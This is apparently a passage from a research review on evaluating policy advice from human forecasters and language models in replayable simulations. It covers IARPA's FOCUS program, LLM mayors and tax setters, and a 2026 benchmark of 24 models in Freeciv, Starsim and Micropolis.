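Naugle and colleagues expected the teams to do worse in more complex societies, but on several measures the teams explained and predicted those societies better. This probably doesn't mean that complexity helps. The first round had strict limits on data, and the second had nearly the same rules with more data. The third had more complex societies, but the teams could get all the data they wanted and had more practice by then. Complexity, data and practice changed together, so the program can't separate their effects.

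The results also showed no clear sign that understanding causes led to better advice. On their own, scores from the explain test accounted for about 1% of the variation in prediction scores and 9% of the variation in prescription scores. A statistical model that combined an explain score with three other factors accounted for 66% of the variation in prescription scores, and it accounted for much less without the explain score. Naugle and colleagues take this as some evidence that causal understanding is valuable. But they selected the four factors from 22 candidates to fit only 18 scores, and such a search can easily find a good fit by chance.

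The teams also said they largely ignored their causal diagrams when predicting and prescribing. The results are therefore little evidence of how useful a good diagram would be to an advisor who used it.

The amount of data a team collected had no significant relationship with any of its scores. A third team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested the effect of more data more directly by applying the same methods to the other teams' first-round data and then to everything the simulations had recorded. In the disaster response society, it found 26% of the true causal links with all the data, up from 14% with Chicago's data and 16% with Johns Hopkins's. But in the financial governance society, using all the data led to more false discoveries. Only 36% of the variables the team named were real, down from 50% with Chicago's data and 47% with Johns Hopkins's.

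Only two teams took every test, so it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects the method or the team. Scores are also not comparable between societies, because each builder wrote its own questions and decided what was acceptable. A 40% score in disaster response may have been harder to earn than 100% in urban life. The teams completed the prediction and prescription tests for geopolitical conflict, but nobody could score them because of a problem with the simulation's results. The Chicago team understood the conflict society least, so its scores there would have been the best test of whether it could still give good advice.

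### Language models in charge

More recently, researchers have let language models set policy in simulated cities and economies. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small model, play the mayor of a city of one million people for a year. Each week, the model read the latest case count and chose how much to restrict businesses, from 0% to 100%. The researchers compared four versions of the mayor over ten runs each, with the same random seeds.

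Giving the model a paragraph about how epidemics spread and respond to restrictions cut infections by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten copies of the model, without the paragraph, increased infections by about a third. Doing both cut infections by about half. Poor forecasts don't seem to explain why averaging alone did so badly, because forecasting errors fell across the four versions. In a second city, where people became more careful on their own when cases rose, averaging alone made less difference, while the paragraph cut infections by about a third, with or without averaging.

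These results show that the mayor's instructions affect the epidemic, but they don't show which mayor governed best, because the researchers counted infections and not the harm restrictions caused. In the first city, each infected person infects about two others without restrictions, and closing everything cuts transmission by 80%. Holding restrictions at 65% all year would lower the number to 2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.65) = 0.96, and there would be hardly any epidemic. A mayor who did this would see fewer infections than any of the four versions did. But the prompt told the mayor to keep the city open unless cases clearly justified restrictions, so a mayor whose city had more infections may have been following its instructions better.

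In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem. They had language models choose public health measures for US states, and used a model trained on epidemic data to estimate hospital admissions over the next eight weeks. During the Omicron wave, the language model's policies led to an estimated 46% fewer admissions than the policies the states actually followed. When it also had lessons from earlier simulated epidemics, the reduction was 59%, compared with 38% for the best of three conventional optimisation methods.

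To check whether the language model was just stricter, the researchers compared it with a simple rule that tightened measures in proportion to the epidemic's severity. At the same overall strictness, the rule achieved only about three-fifths of the reduction that the language model achieved without the lessons. This is good evidence that the timing and choice of measures mattered in the simulator. The comparison doesn't test whether the model would have governed better than state officials, who also had to keep schools open, obey courts and protect jobs.

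*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) used a fixed quota to limit how far its agents could restrict travel between five states. Over six weeks, the agents' policy led to 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths than the policy actually followed. The study also ran policies based on expert experience and policies chosen at random. Random policies are a useful baseline because, if they also outperform the historical policy, the agents' improvement over it is little evidence of the advisor's skill.

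*Economic World Model* (2026) ran a similar experiment in economics, comparing a language model that chose taxes directly with one that first tried out its ideas in an economic simulator. Trying them out raised social welfare by about 6%, and by about 6.5% when an epidemic hit the simulated economy. But the researchers also judged the policies by simulated outcomes, so the second model could practise under conditions similar to the test, which a finance minister can't do.

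In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model's tax policy had a better social outcome than three other tax systems, including one based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal taxes. The formula is optimal only if its assumptions hold, so another policy can outperform it. The model's policy may reflect a better account of taxation than the formula does, or the simulated households may simply have behaved in ways that the formula doesn't allow for.

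### War games without a scored alternative

A war game can also put language models in a policy setting, but it doesn't usually show whether a decision was right. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the CIA and IQT, a non-profit technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies. In April 2025, six people developed a response to a crisis between fictional countries, each with an AI assistant that had a chosen personality, such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Strategist. In Snow Globe, a language model can also play foreign leaders, invent events and decide what happens after any move.

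The organisers judged the game by surveying the players, who rated it 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered, and all who answered agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate". Nobody went back to the same moment in the crisis, made a different decision and compared the results, so the game can't show whether any of the suggestions was good.

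Brennan and colleagues count language models' tendency to make things up as a benefit, because the game needs events that nobody planned. This is reasonable for training officers or finding new ideas, but it's a weakness in a scored test, where recommendations would be judged against invented consequences. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, make the same distinction for economic policy. A language model's response can sound reasonable without fitting how an economy works, so they place the model in six standard economic simulators that they can copy and rerun.

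Snow Globe can play many automated games, so an evaluator could fork a crisis and compare two decisions, but the result would depend on the language model behind the game. In early trials, a small model, Mistral 7B, often favoured negotiation even when playing a character who shouldn't. If it played the enemy, a reckless threat might succeed because the enemy was too willing to talk. Like other societies of language models, Snow Globe is more useful for suggesting ideas to test in a simulator with fixed rules than for scoring decisions.

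### Advice that works only in the simulator

A recommendation can also score well because of a quirk of the simulator, a rule or omission that makes a policy work there but not elsewhere. For example, the year of 65% restrictions prevents the epidemic in the first of Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's cities, where everybody obeys the mayor and nobody gets tired of obeying. Suppose people complied only half as much, so that closing everything cut transmission by 40% instead of 80%. Each infected person would then infect 1.48 others at 65% restrictions, and 1.2 even if the mayor closed everything, so neither policy would stop the epidemic.

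The risk is greatest when an advisor can try out thousands of policies before recommending one, because the search will find whatever scores best, including policies that exploit mistakes in the program. To detect this, the evaluator should keep the recommendation fixed, change a rule that the real policy shouldn't depend on, and run all the options again. If the recommended policy goes from best to worst while the others hardly change, it probably depended on that rule.

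A recommendation can fail under altered rules without being faulty. For example, closing schools should stop working if the evaluator makes disease spread in homes instead of schools. In that case, the evaluator should give the advisor a new world report and check whether its recommendation changes, as with the altered Freeciv rules.

Memon and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They developed policies in a model trained on simulated epidemics, then carried out the same policies in the original simulator. The language model's best version reduced hospital admissions by 25.5% in the simulator, compared with 22.0% in the learned model. The six methods they compared ranked the same in both, and each method's effect in the simulator was between 0.97 and 1.16 times its effect in the learned model. This is good evidence that the results didn't depend on errors in the learned model. However, the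 learned model was trained on data from the simulator, so the results could still depend on a quirk that both share.

Lessons from California and New York helped the language model in other states during the same kind of epidemic, reducing admissions by a further 9.0%. But the model had learned from the Omicron wave, when extra restrictions achieved little, to respond weakly. When the researchers applied those lessons to a first wave in which nobody was immune, its response was too weak and outcomes were 12.1% worse.

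The 59% reduction in the Omicron wave has not been checked this way, because it came from a model trained on real data, and there is no original simulator of the United States in which to run the policies. An evaluator could instead run them in several epidemic models that other groups have built.

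## How human forecasters did in the IARPA FOCUS program

Most of the evidence on how accurately people answer "what would have happened" questions about simulated worlds comes from IARPA's FOCUS program. FOCUS showed forecasters the history of a simulated world and asked how things would have gone if one fact had been different. Researchers checked the answers by rerunning the simulation. Lee and colleagues describe their vaccination questions as based on the same idea. There is also some evidence from a small pilot with their Freeciv reports, which they designed for people as well as language models.

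In its 2017 notice, IARPA asked for step-by-step methods for individuals and teams to reason about what-ifs, so that analysts could use the same steps when reviewing past failures. Finding the best forecasters was not its main aim. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave July 2018 as the program's planned start.

### Teams and rules

The most detailed public account of the first round is an article that the business news site Quartz published in 2020. It describes four teams:

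- Good Judgment entered 30 superforecasters, who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments about world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers worked with them.
- Raytheon BBN, a research company, advertised in Dayton, Ohio, for people willing to work 40 hours over two weeks. It accepted those who did well enough on intelligence and personality tests.
- Charles River Analytics, another research company, tested a method of its own called RAMPAGE.
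- The control group consisted of students training as intelligence analysts at Mercyhurst University in Pennsylvania. They worked in small teams and had no extra training in counterfactual forecasting.

Raytheon BBN's method had eight steps, which alternated between working alone and talking to teammates, because a group that starts by talking may agree too early. Charles River Analytics' RAMPAGE was meant to help analysts think of other paths that events could have taken. In *The “What If” Continuum*, the company explains that biases such as anchoring can keep analysts on the path that events actually took. Its contract was worth $4.5 million if IARPA took up an option to extend it.

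The first round used four simulations. In Civilization V, a commercial strategy game, computer players built rival empires. ReconBlindChess is a form of chess in which players can't see their opponent's pieces. CritterWorld simulated the spread of species, and PurplePox simulated a deadly epidemic on a fictional island.

Tetlock explained some of the rules in a 2019 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. The forecasters could see the whole Civilization V board and the complete history of a game, but they couldn't read the program's code, so they didn't know how much of the game depended on chance. IARPA also banned machine learning, because a program could have played millions of games and learned the answers. The teams couldn't change something in a game and see what happened, either. Tetlock said these limits put them in much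 the same position as intelligence analysts, who have to work out what would have happened from whatever clues they have.

### The Incas without their river

One question was whether the Incas would still have dominated a Civilization V game if the river around their capital had dried up at turn 0. In the game as played, they became the leading power around turn 400 and were by far the strongest by turn 500. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that competed in DARPA's Ground Truth program wrote the world report, which had 57 pages of charts, tables and analysis.

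Quartz describes how two members of the Good Judgment team approached questions about this game. Neither had played Civilization before FOCUS. Ezra Karger, then a PhD student in economics and later a co-author of the reciprocal scoring study, began without reading the report. The team had been allowed to run 50 ordinary games with six civilizations each, which gave 300 observations. Karger counted how often a civilization's population at turn 150 fell into each of the ranges forecasters had to choose between. This gave him a starting estimate that wasn't influenced by the story of the Incas' rise.

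Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, started by condensing the report to about 200 words, keeping only what seemed to matter for the forecast. The team called this "gisting".

They considered the river only after that. They searched online forums, questioned teammates who knew the game, and argued about it on video calls. One argument was that losing the river might even help the Incas, because their rivals would attack stronger civilizations first.

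The practice games were more useful for the starting estimate than for the river's effect. The team could have compared civilizations whose capitals were on rivers with those whose capitals weren't, but that comparison would estimate a natural conditional. Capitals on rivers might also have had better farmland or more distant enemies, so the forecasters still had to reason about causes to estimate what drying up this river would do.

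Knowing Civilization V well helped forecasters less than one might expect. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that some people who knew a lot about the game made poor forecasts, while others who knew little did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that good players may know the best move without knowing what would follow from moves they would never consider. That seems plausible, and it matters for policy advice because a minister may ask about an option that an expert would have dismissed.

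### What counted as the right answer

According to Quartz, the correct answers to the questions about closing schools in the epidemic and losing the river in Civilization V were averages over many reruns. If so, FOCUS asked forecasters a unit-level question, about the one history they had read to the end, but scored them against the answer to an interventional question.

IARPA's summary of the program gives its central question as how history would have been different if "actor X had instead done action Y on date Z". This sounds like a question about one history, but IARPA's published descriptions don't explain how the researchers computed the answer.

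As in the hospital example, the two answers can differ widely, which could have affected which forecasters did well. Suppose the Incas dominate in 30% of games from this starting position with the river and in 20% without it. Averaging over reruns without the river gives 20%, but holding fixed the luck of the displayed game, in which the Incas did dominate, could give as much as 67% (0.20/0.30).

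Forecasters who, like Karger, start from how civilizations usually fare therefore tend to score better against an average than those who read 57 pages about an Inca triumph and conclude that the Incas were bound to win. Base rates are a good starting point under either rule, but the forecasters' success with them is weaker evidence about questions that hold the original history's luck fixed.

An average was probably the more practical choice for the Inca question. The change came at turn 0, so little of the original game's luck would have carried over unless the program matched its random draws. An average is less suitable when the change comes late in a history, because an analyst can then learn from how events turned out.

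### First-round results

Good Judgment came first, with an accuracy score 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's. Raytheon BBN was second, at 0.37, and Charles River did about as well as the control group. Good Judgment won three of the five rounds of Civilization V and every round of the other three simulations. Its forecasters answered 100 questions over about a year.

All of these numbers come from the journalist's account in Quartz, which noted that nobody had yet published research on the results. The article doesn't explain what the standard deviation measures. If it is the spread of scores among individual forecasters in the control group, and those scores follow a bell curve, an average Good Judgment forecaster was more accurate than about 73% of the control group, and an average Raytheon BBN forecaster more accurate than about 64%.

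Good Judgment's lead is unlikely to have been luck. If all four teams had been equally good, a given team would have won at least three of the five Civilization V rounds about 10% of the time. The chance of doing that and also winning every round of the other simulations would have been about 1 in 600, even if each of those simulations had only one round.

Good Judgment differed from the control group in its people, its methods and probably the time it spent, so its lead can't be credited to starting from base rates. Raytheon BBN's result is more encouraging for training ordinary analysts, because its forecasters had no record of success. But the company selected them with tests, so part of its lead may also have come from the people rather than the eight steps.

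Earlier tournaments about real events give some idea of what might make up such a lead. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues analysed four years of Good Judgment's forecasts. Training raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, and working in a team raised it by 0.18. Superforecasters scored a further 0.23 higher, partly because they worked with other top forecasters. Trained superforecasters would therefore be about 0.32 standard deviations ahead of an untrained team like the FOCUS control group. This is about half the lead that Quartz reported, though the two studies may not have measured standard deviations in the same way.

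Karvetski and colleagues also used software to detect whether forecasters compared an event with similar past events. Those who did so more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32 in Good Judgment's tournaments and 0.18 in another tournament with 485 forecasters. Comparisons predicted accuracy better than the length of the explanation did, but even the higher correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. The study is evidence that Karger's approach is a good habit, but it doesn't show that the approach won FOCUS.

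Charles River's result is a reason to be cautious about methods that encourage people to imagine more alternatives. Imagining more alternatives had already distorted people's probabilities in Tetlock's experiments on the Cuban missile crisis. But one round is too little evidence to reject RAMPAGE, and the company may have improved it later.

It is unclear whether the ranking lasted. IARPA says in its summary that hundreds of people made predictions and that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no scores. Neither IARPA nor the Johns Hopkins laboratory appears to have published final results, so the claim of improvement is IARPA's judgement of its own program.

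### Experts on the simulated epidemic

Quartz called PurplePox the hardest of the four simulations to predict. The forecasters had data from one county and had to estimate what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early. Karger read about epidemic models and fitted one to the data, while Rich wrote a 150-word gist. Karger said afterwards that exponential growth is very hard to predict. A small error in the growth rate soon leads to a large error in the predicted size of the epidemic. After 60 days, an epidemic that grows by 12% a day is about three times the size of one that starts at the same size and grows by 10% a day.

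Several epidemiologists had volunteered to advise the team. When Tetlock and Mellers asked them to forecast too, their answers were "way off", as Mellers put it, even though they knew the kind of model behind PurplePox. The superforecasters were the most accurate of the four teams on the epidemic.

This is weak evidence against relying on experts. Quartz doesn't report how many epidemiologists took part, how long they spent on the task or how large their errors were, and the judgement comes from a researcher on the winning team. The epidemiologists may have assumed that PurplePox spread like a real disease, or may have answered quickly as a favour. Karger and Rich both said that talking to them helped a lot. An expert can explain how school closures work and still give a poor estimate of their effect in an unfamiliar world, so a ministry might do well to ask experts to explain the mechanism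 and practised forecasters to estimate the effect.

### Whose estimates to count

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a later study from the Raytheon BBN team by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, examined how to combine the estimates of people who work together. Members of the public worked in teams of three. Each participant had an hour's training on one of five simulations: CritterWorld, the board game Stratego, the card game Hanabi, Pathwayz or the traffic simulator ABStreets. They then spent three hours learning and practising a structured method called IMPACT.

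Each team answered 18 questions, six about each of three counterfactual scenarios, in 12 hours of work over six days. IMPACT had three steps:

1. Study the background material, find out what happened in the actual history, and look for similar cases.
2. Draw up a causal model with at least five factors, giving the direction and size of each one's influence, and make an initial forecast.
3. Discuss disagreements with the team and make a revised forecast.

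The researchers compared ten ways of combining the forecasts with an unweighted average. A negative number means a smaller error:

| Way of combining forecasts | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Include each person's earlier forecasts as well as the final one | −0.0066 |
| More weight for following the process | −0.0052 |
| More weight for taking part in discussion | −0.0047 |
| More weight for words that suggest weighing opposing views | −0.0041 |
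| More weight for scores on numeracy and reasoning tests | −0.0023 |
| More weight for self-confidence | −0.0009 |
| More weight for performance in training | −0.0007 |
| More weight for self-confidence and teammates' confidence together | +0.0007 |
| More weight for accuracy on factual outcomes | +0.0019 |
| More weight for teammates' confidence | +0.0034 |

Including earlier forecasts helped most, even though people had thought longer and heard more arguments by the time they made their final forecast. An average can be more accurate than the best forecast in it if the errors partly cancel. For example, if a person's final forecasts are typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the initial ones by 12, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two is typically wrong by about 9.5 points. If the correlation is above 0.65, the average is less accurate than the final forecast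 alone. Widmer and colleagues point out that people had done most of their causal analysis before making their initial forecasts, so these weren't wild guesses.

All the differences are small. If the researchers used something like a Brier score, a reduction of 0.0066 from 0.25 would be less than 3%. The results table has no margins of error, and the best of ten methods will often look good partly by luck, so the exact order is weak evidence of which methods are better.

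The poor result for teammates' confidence fits a separate experiment by Mellers and colleagues, described in Quartz. People answered questions such as the population of a country, discussed them in a group and answered again. They nearly always thought the discussion had helped, but only about half became more accurate. Discussion tended to improve accuracy when the most confident people knew the most, and to reduce it when they knew the least.

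Weighting people by their accuracy on factual outcomes made the team's answers slightly worse. The poster doesn't define "factual outcome accuracy", but IMPACT's first step asked people to find out what had happened in the actual history, so the measure may reflect careful reading rather than forecasting skill. The study therefore doesn't show that an ordinary forecasting record is useless for choosing a counterfactual advisor.

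Even a real forecasting record can be a bad basis for weights if it is short. Suppose three equally good forecasters have independent errors, with an average squared error of 100 each. If their forecasts are weighted equally, the average has a squared error of 33. If one of them has had a lucky run and gets 60% of the weight, with 20% for each of the others, the squared error rises to 44. But if that person really were much better, and the other two had a squared error of 300 each, the same weights would lower the team's error from 78 with equal weights to 60. With three people and few questions, it is hard to tell whether the top forecaster is better or just lucky.

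In the first round, however, Good Judgment chose its forecasters for their long records on real events, and they did best on the simulated counterfactual questions. Picking the top 2% of a large group is very different from deciding how much to trust each of three people who passed the same tests and had the same training. It therefore seems reasonable to shortlist advisors by their long forecasting records, but an evaluator can't use those records to identify which of them is best at counterfactuals. To find out, the evaluator could ask everyone on the shortlist two sets of questions about the same simulated worlds, one about what happens next and one about what would have happened under another policy, and see whether the same people do well on both.

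## How language models have done

Two studies have tested language models in replayable worlds. Lee and colleagues published the first, a small pilot with Freeciv games, in June 2026. Their second, published in November, tested 24 models in Freeciv, Starsim and Micropolis, with 1,000 replays from each snapshot. These studies, and an earlier one that used short computer programs, show how well models predict the direction and size of a change's effect, and how well they infer the hidden conditions behind a particular outcome.

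### The June 2026 pilot

The pilot tested two changes to a Freeciv game: turning a civilization into a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, forecast the unaltered game, then answered the same questions knowing about the change. Lee and colleagues compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game. They defined the *gain* as how much knowing about the change improved the Brier score.

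All nine models had a positive average gain for both changes, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This consistency is encouraging, but a model can gain without understanding the policy at all. Suppose it gives every event a 20% chance and half of them happen in the altered game, for an average Brier score of 0.34. If news of the republic only makes its forecasts less confident, raising them all to 40%, its score improves to 0.26, a larger gain than any in the pilot.

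The models also had plenty of room to improve. Even in the unaltered games, their average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

The pilot's placebo test is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a sentence with the same "if" wording as the republic question but no real content. Its Brier score hardly changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real news about the republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is much worse. That seems to contradict the positive gains, but the two results can both be true if the altered game was much harder to predict. Here is an invented event that doesn't happen in the original game but does happen once the civilization is a republic:

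| Forecast | Game used for scoring | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, before hearing about the republic | Original | 0.04 |
| 20%, before hearing about the republic | Altered | 0.64 |
| 30%, after hearing about the republic | Altered | 0.49 |

The model's gain is 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15, even though its score worsened from 0.04 to 0.49. Opus 4.5 had a positive gain only if its original forecasts scored worse than 0.360 in the altered game. Lee and colleagues don't report that score, and Opus 4.5 wasn't one of the nine models with published gains, so we can't tell whether the news made its forecasts better or worse.

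Lee and colleagues took the jump to 0.360 as a sign that the model was responding to the republic and not just to the word "if". But a model that ignored the news could show the same jump, because its forecasts would be scored against a different game. The test should have measured how far the forecasts moved, as the November study did.

The pilot also included ten members of the public. They read reports on two games and answered 24 questions about cities, technologies and treasuries by dividing their probability among five ranges. The average person scored 0.171 and the group's combined forecast scored 0.154, where lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over the five ranges would have scored 0.152, so the group did no better than someone who hadn't read the reports. This is weak evidence of what people can do with more time or training, such as the forecasters in FOCUS had. The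 group's scores also can't be compared with the models' scores, because the models answered many more questions, about more games, in a different format.

### The models in the November study

The 24 models in the November study ranged from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and colleagues collected the forecasts in September 2026, so the study doesn't include the strongest current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

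The models also did little reasoning before answering. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting each model offered. For four models they could only set a token budget, which they put at 1,024, and another four had no setting to change. In Starsim, Claude Opus 5 used about 340 tokens of reasoning per answer, and GPT-5 used none. The setting had no effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which used about 18,000 tokens per answer and was the second most accurate model on epidemics without a vaccine.

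More reasoning seems to help more in Starsim than in Freeciv. When Lee and colleagues ran the Starsim questions at each provider's default reasoning setting, the average scaled error under vaccination was 0.47, compared with 0.65 at the lowest setting. Both figures use answers that they later corrected, so the comparison is only rough. In Freeciv, they raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 questions. Five improved slightly, but all seven still did worse than a constant guess of 50%. The main results may therefore understate what these models can do in Starsim, where a good answer depends largely on calculation, but there is less reason to think so for Freeciv.

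### Freeciv: the right direction but the wrong size

In Freeciv, the models forecast an event, learned one true fact about turns 61 to 90, and forecast the event again. In nearly half of the 400 cases, the fact was that a civilization had lost at least three cities, and in another 90 it was that two civilizations had gone to war. Nobody imposed these losses or wars, so these natural conditionals test how well a model uses new information rather than how well it predicts a policy's effect.

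When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they judged the size of the change poorly. Averaged over the models, a forecast moved by 17 points, while the true probability moved by 7.

A forecast can move in the right direction and still get worse. Suppose the original forecast was exactly right, the true probability then shifts by Δ, and the model moves its forecast by d. The improvement in the excess Brier score is

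2dΔ − d² = d(2Δ − d)

This is negative whenever the model's estimate moves more than twice as far as it should. If the true probability rises from 40% to 47% and the model's estimate rises from 40% to 57%, its error grows from 7 to 10 percentage points.

On average, when the true shift was 10 points larger, the models moved their forecasts by roughly 10 points more. But the individual moves were scattered widely around the right size, including in the many cases where the fact hardly mattered. A minister therefore couldn't correct these forecasts by scaling them all by the same factor, the way halving would correct the estimates of an advisor that always doubled the true effect.

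The worst results came when the news was about the same quantity the model had to forecast, for example when it learned that a civilization had lost three cities and had to forecast how many it would have later. On these questions, the news made 23 of the 24 models less accurate, with GPT-5.6 Sol the exception. Freeciv civilizations usually grow quickly after turn 60, so the models may have mistaken a temporary setback for a lasting one. On the other questions, the news helped a little on average.

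Across all 400 cases, only seven models improved on their original forecasts. None beat the base rate for the same kind of question in other games, which ignores the news altogether:

| Forecast | Excess Brier score after the news |
|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models | 0.119 |
| Best model (o3) | 0.089 |
| Base rate from other games | 0.064 |
| Exact probability before the news | 0.015 |

The last row shows that a forecaster who knew how likely each event was to begin with, but ignored the news, would have had about a sixth of the best model's loss, so the news wasn't the models' main problem.

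The models responded to the content of the news, not only to being asked again. When Lee and colleagues repeated questions without any new information, the average forecast moved by 2.7 points, compared with 18.7 points after a real fact on the same questions. But models differed widely in how much they moved without new information. GPT-5.5 moved by less than 0.1 points, while Kimi K2 moved by 8.1. If Kimi K2 predicts that a policy will change a probability by 8 points, that change may therefore come only from repeating the question.

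The models' starting errors came from overestimating unlikely events and badly underestimating likely ones. Without any news, their average forecast was 26% for events with a true probability of about 9%, but only 38% for events with a true probability of about 91%.

The models did much better when comparing two civilizations. On questions such as whether the Peruvians would have a larger population than the Latvians, their forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, and their correlation with the truth was 0.48, compared with 0.19 over all questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. Many comparisons depend on who is ahead in the report, whereas a question about reaching a fixed number of cities requires estimating how fast cities grow. The models underestimated that growth. The true value should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but it did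 so 56% to 69% of the time, depending on how far ahead the models had to forecast.

The models' Freeciv rankings can mislead for the same reason. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on rare events but 22nd on events with middling probabilities, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on middling events but 18th on rare ones. Models that gave low probabilities to everything did well on rare events and badly on the rest, so a high rank on either set may reflect a habit of answering high or low rather than an understanding of the game.

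### Starsim: forecasts under vaccination

Starsim is the only world in the November study where the models forecast the results of a policy. Of the 24 models, 23 answered all the vaccination questions. All 23 beat the "independence" baseline, which predicts the vaccinated epidemics from unvaccinated ones in other worlds, but that baseline is weak, for the reasons given in an earlier section. A more informative test scores two sets of each model's forecasts against the vaccinated epidemics: those it made for the vaccinated epidemics, and those it made for the same epidemics without a vaccine. The forecasts made for the vaccinated epidemics were more accurate for 22 of the 23 models, so nearly all of them used the information about the vaccine to improve their forecasts.

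Without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat the SIR equations: GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable, GPT-5.6 Sol, o3 and GPT-5.5. The equations were at a disadvantage because they gave a single number, while the models gave a range. The models could have done the same calculation from the report.

The table shows the models' average error in predicting new infections between day 20 and day 40, beyond the unavoidable error. The last row gives the true number of infections for comparison.

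| Excess error in people | No vaccine | 25% vaccinated | 50% vaccinated | 90% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 65 | 56 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 95 | 41 | 22 |
| Claude Fable | 61 | 70 | 54 | 145 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 57 | 183 | 136 | 88 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 638 | 627 | 431 | 84 |
| Average model | 272 | 239 | 142 | 78 |
| SIR equations | 88 | – | – | – |
| True median, average of four epidemics | 1,914 | 1,240 | 706 | 149 |

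A model that forecasts an epidemic well can do much worse once a policy is introduced. GPT-5.4 Nano had the best overall score without a vaccine but ranked 18th of 23 with one. Claude Fable did well in three of the columns, but at 90% vaccine coverage its error was almost as large as the number of infections, so predicting no new infections would have been about as accurate.

All of these scores are for the level of infections in one arm. Neither the main results nor the appendices score the change between the vaccinated and unvaccinated arms. We can still put a rough limit on the models' mistakes about that change, because the error in a predicted effect can't be larger than the errors in the two arms added together. (This treats each score as the error in the model's central forecast, which is somewhat too generous to models that gave wide ranges.)

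| | 25% vaccinated | 50% vaccinated | 90% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reduction in infections by day 40 | 674 | 1,208 | 1,765 |
| Largest likely effect error, GPT-5.6 Sol | 145 | 136 | 84 |
| Largest likely effect error, average model | 511 | 414 | 350 |

GPT-5.6 Sol must have predicted the vaccine's effect fairly well, especially at 90% coverage. The scores don't show how well the average model predicted it at 25% coverage. Its errors in the two arms might cancel, making its predicted effect nearly perfect, or they might add up to three-quarters of the true effect. Modest policies are more common than ones that reach 90% of the population, so scores for the predicted effect would be most useful at low coverage. Lee and colleagues have published the models' answers for both arms, so another researcher could calculate these scores.

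The questions about vaccinating the worse-hit of two regions, where 90% coverage reverses their order and 10% to 20% doesn't, give a more direct view of how the models judged the size of an effect. These are some models' average losses in excess bits, where always answering 50% would score about 1:

| | 90% coverage, order reverses | 10–20% coverage, order stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.00 | 0.04 |
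| Claude Opus 5 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 0.04 |
| o4-mini | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1 usually predicted that the leading region would stay ahead, even after a vaccination campaign that almost stopped its epidemic. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini seem to have predicted that any vaccination would reverse the order. Each of these four models would look competent if tested on only one of the two sets. Only seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable, lost less than a quarter of a bit on both sets. A loss of a quarter of a bit corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 84%.

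Lee and colleagues left these questions out of their main results because a fixed rule, based only on which region is ahead in the report, always picks the right side within each set. The answers also come from the replays without a proper saved state. Correcting this probably wouldn't change the answers to the 90% questions, since so large a campaign easily reversed the order. The low-coverage answers are less certain. For each pair of regions, the researchers chose the highest coverage, in steps of 5 points, that kept the order the same, so a small correction could change some of the answers.

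### Micropolis: overestimating rare events

The Micropolis cities had no mayor and no change of policy, but they had earthquakes, floods, plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. As in Freeciv, every model overestimated rare events. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with losses of about 0.05 bits per question. The base rate from other cities had a loss of 0.12 bits, and 16 of the 24 models beat it.

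The size of the overestimates depends partly on how many questions the evaluator puts in each prompt. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving eight of the models the same questions about five cities. The models overestimated rare events by an average of 15 percentage points with one question per prompt, 10 points with four, and 7 points with 50, the number used in the main study. A long list may help because it makes it obvious that so many different disasters can't all be likely. But Lee and colleagues didn't establish the reason, and some models may also have copied example numbers from the instructions. A minister normally asks about one disaster at a time, so the 15-point figure may be the most relevant.

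An advisor that overestimates a risk will usually overestimate the benefit of reducing it too. Suppose a flood has a 1.5% chance of happening and a new barrier would halve it, a benefit of 0.75 percentage points. An advisor that correctly expects the barrier to halve the risk, but puts the chance of a flood at 15%, will predict a benefit of 7.5 points. That could persuade a minister to pay ten times too much for the barrier.

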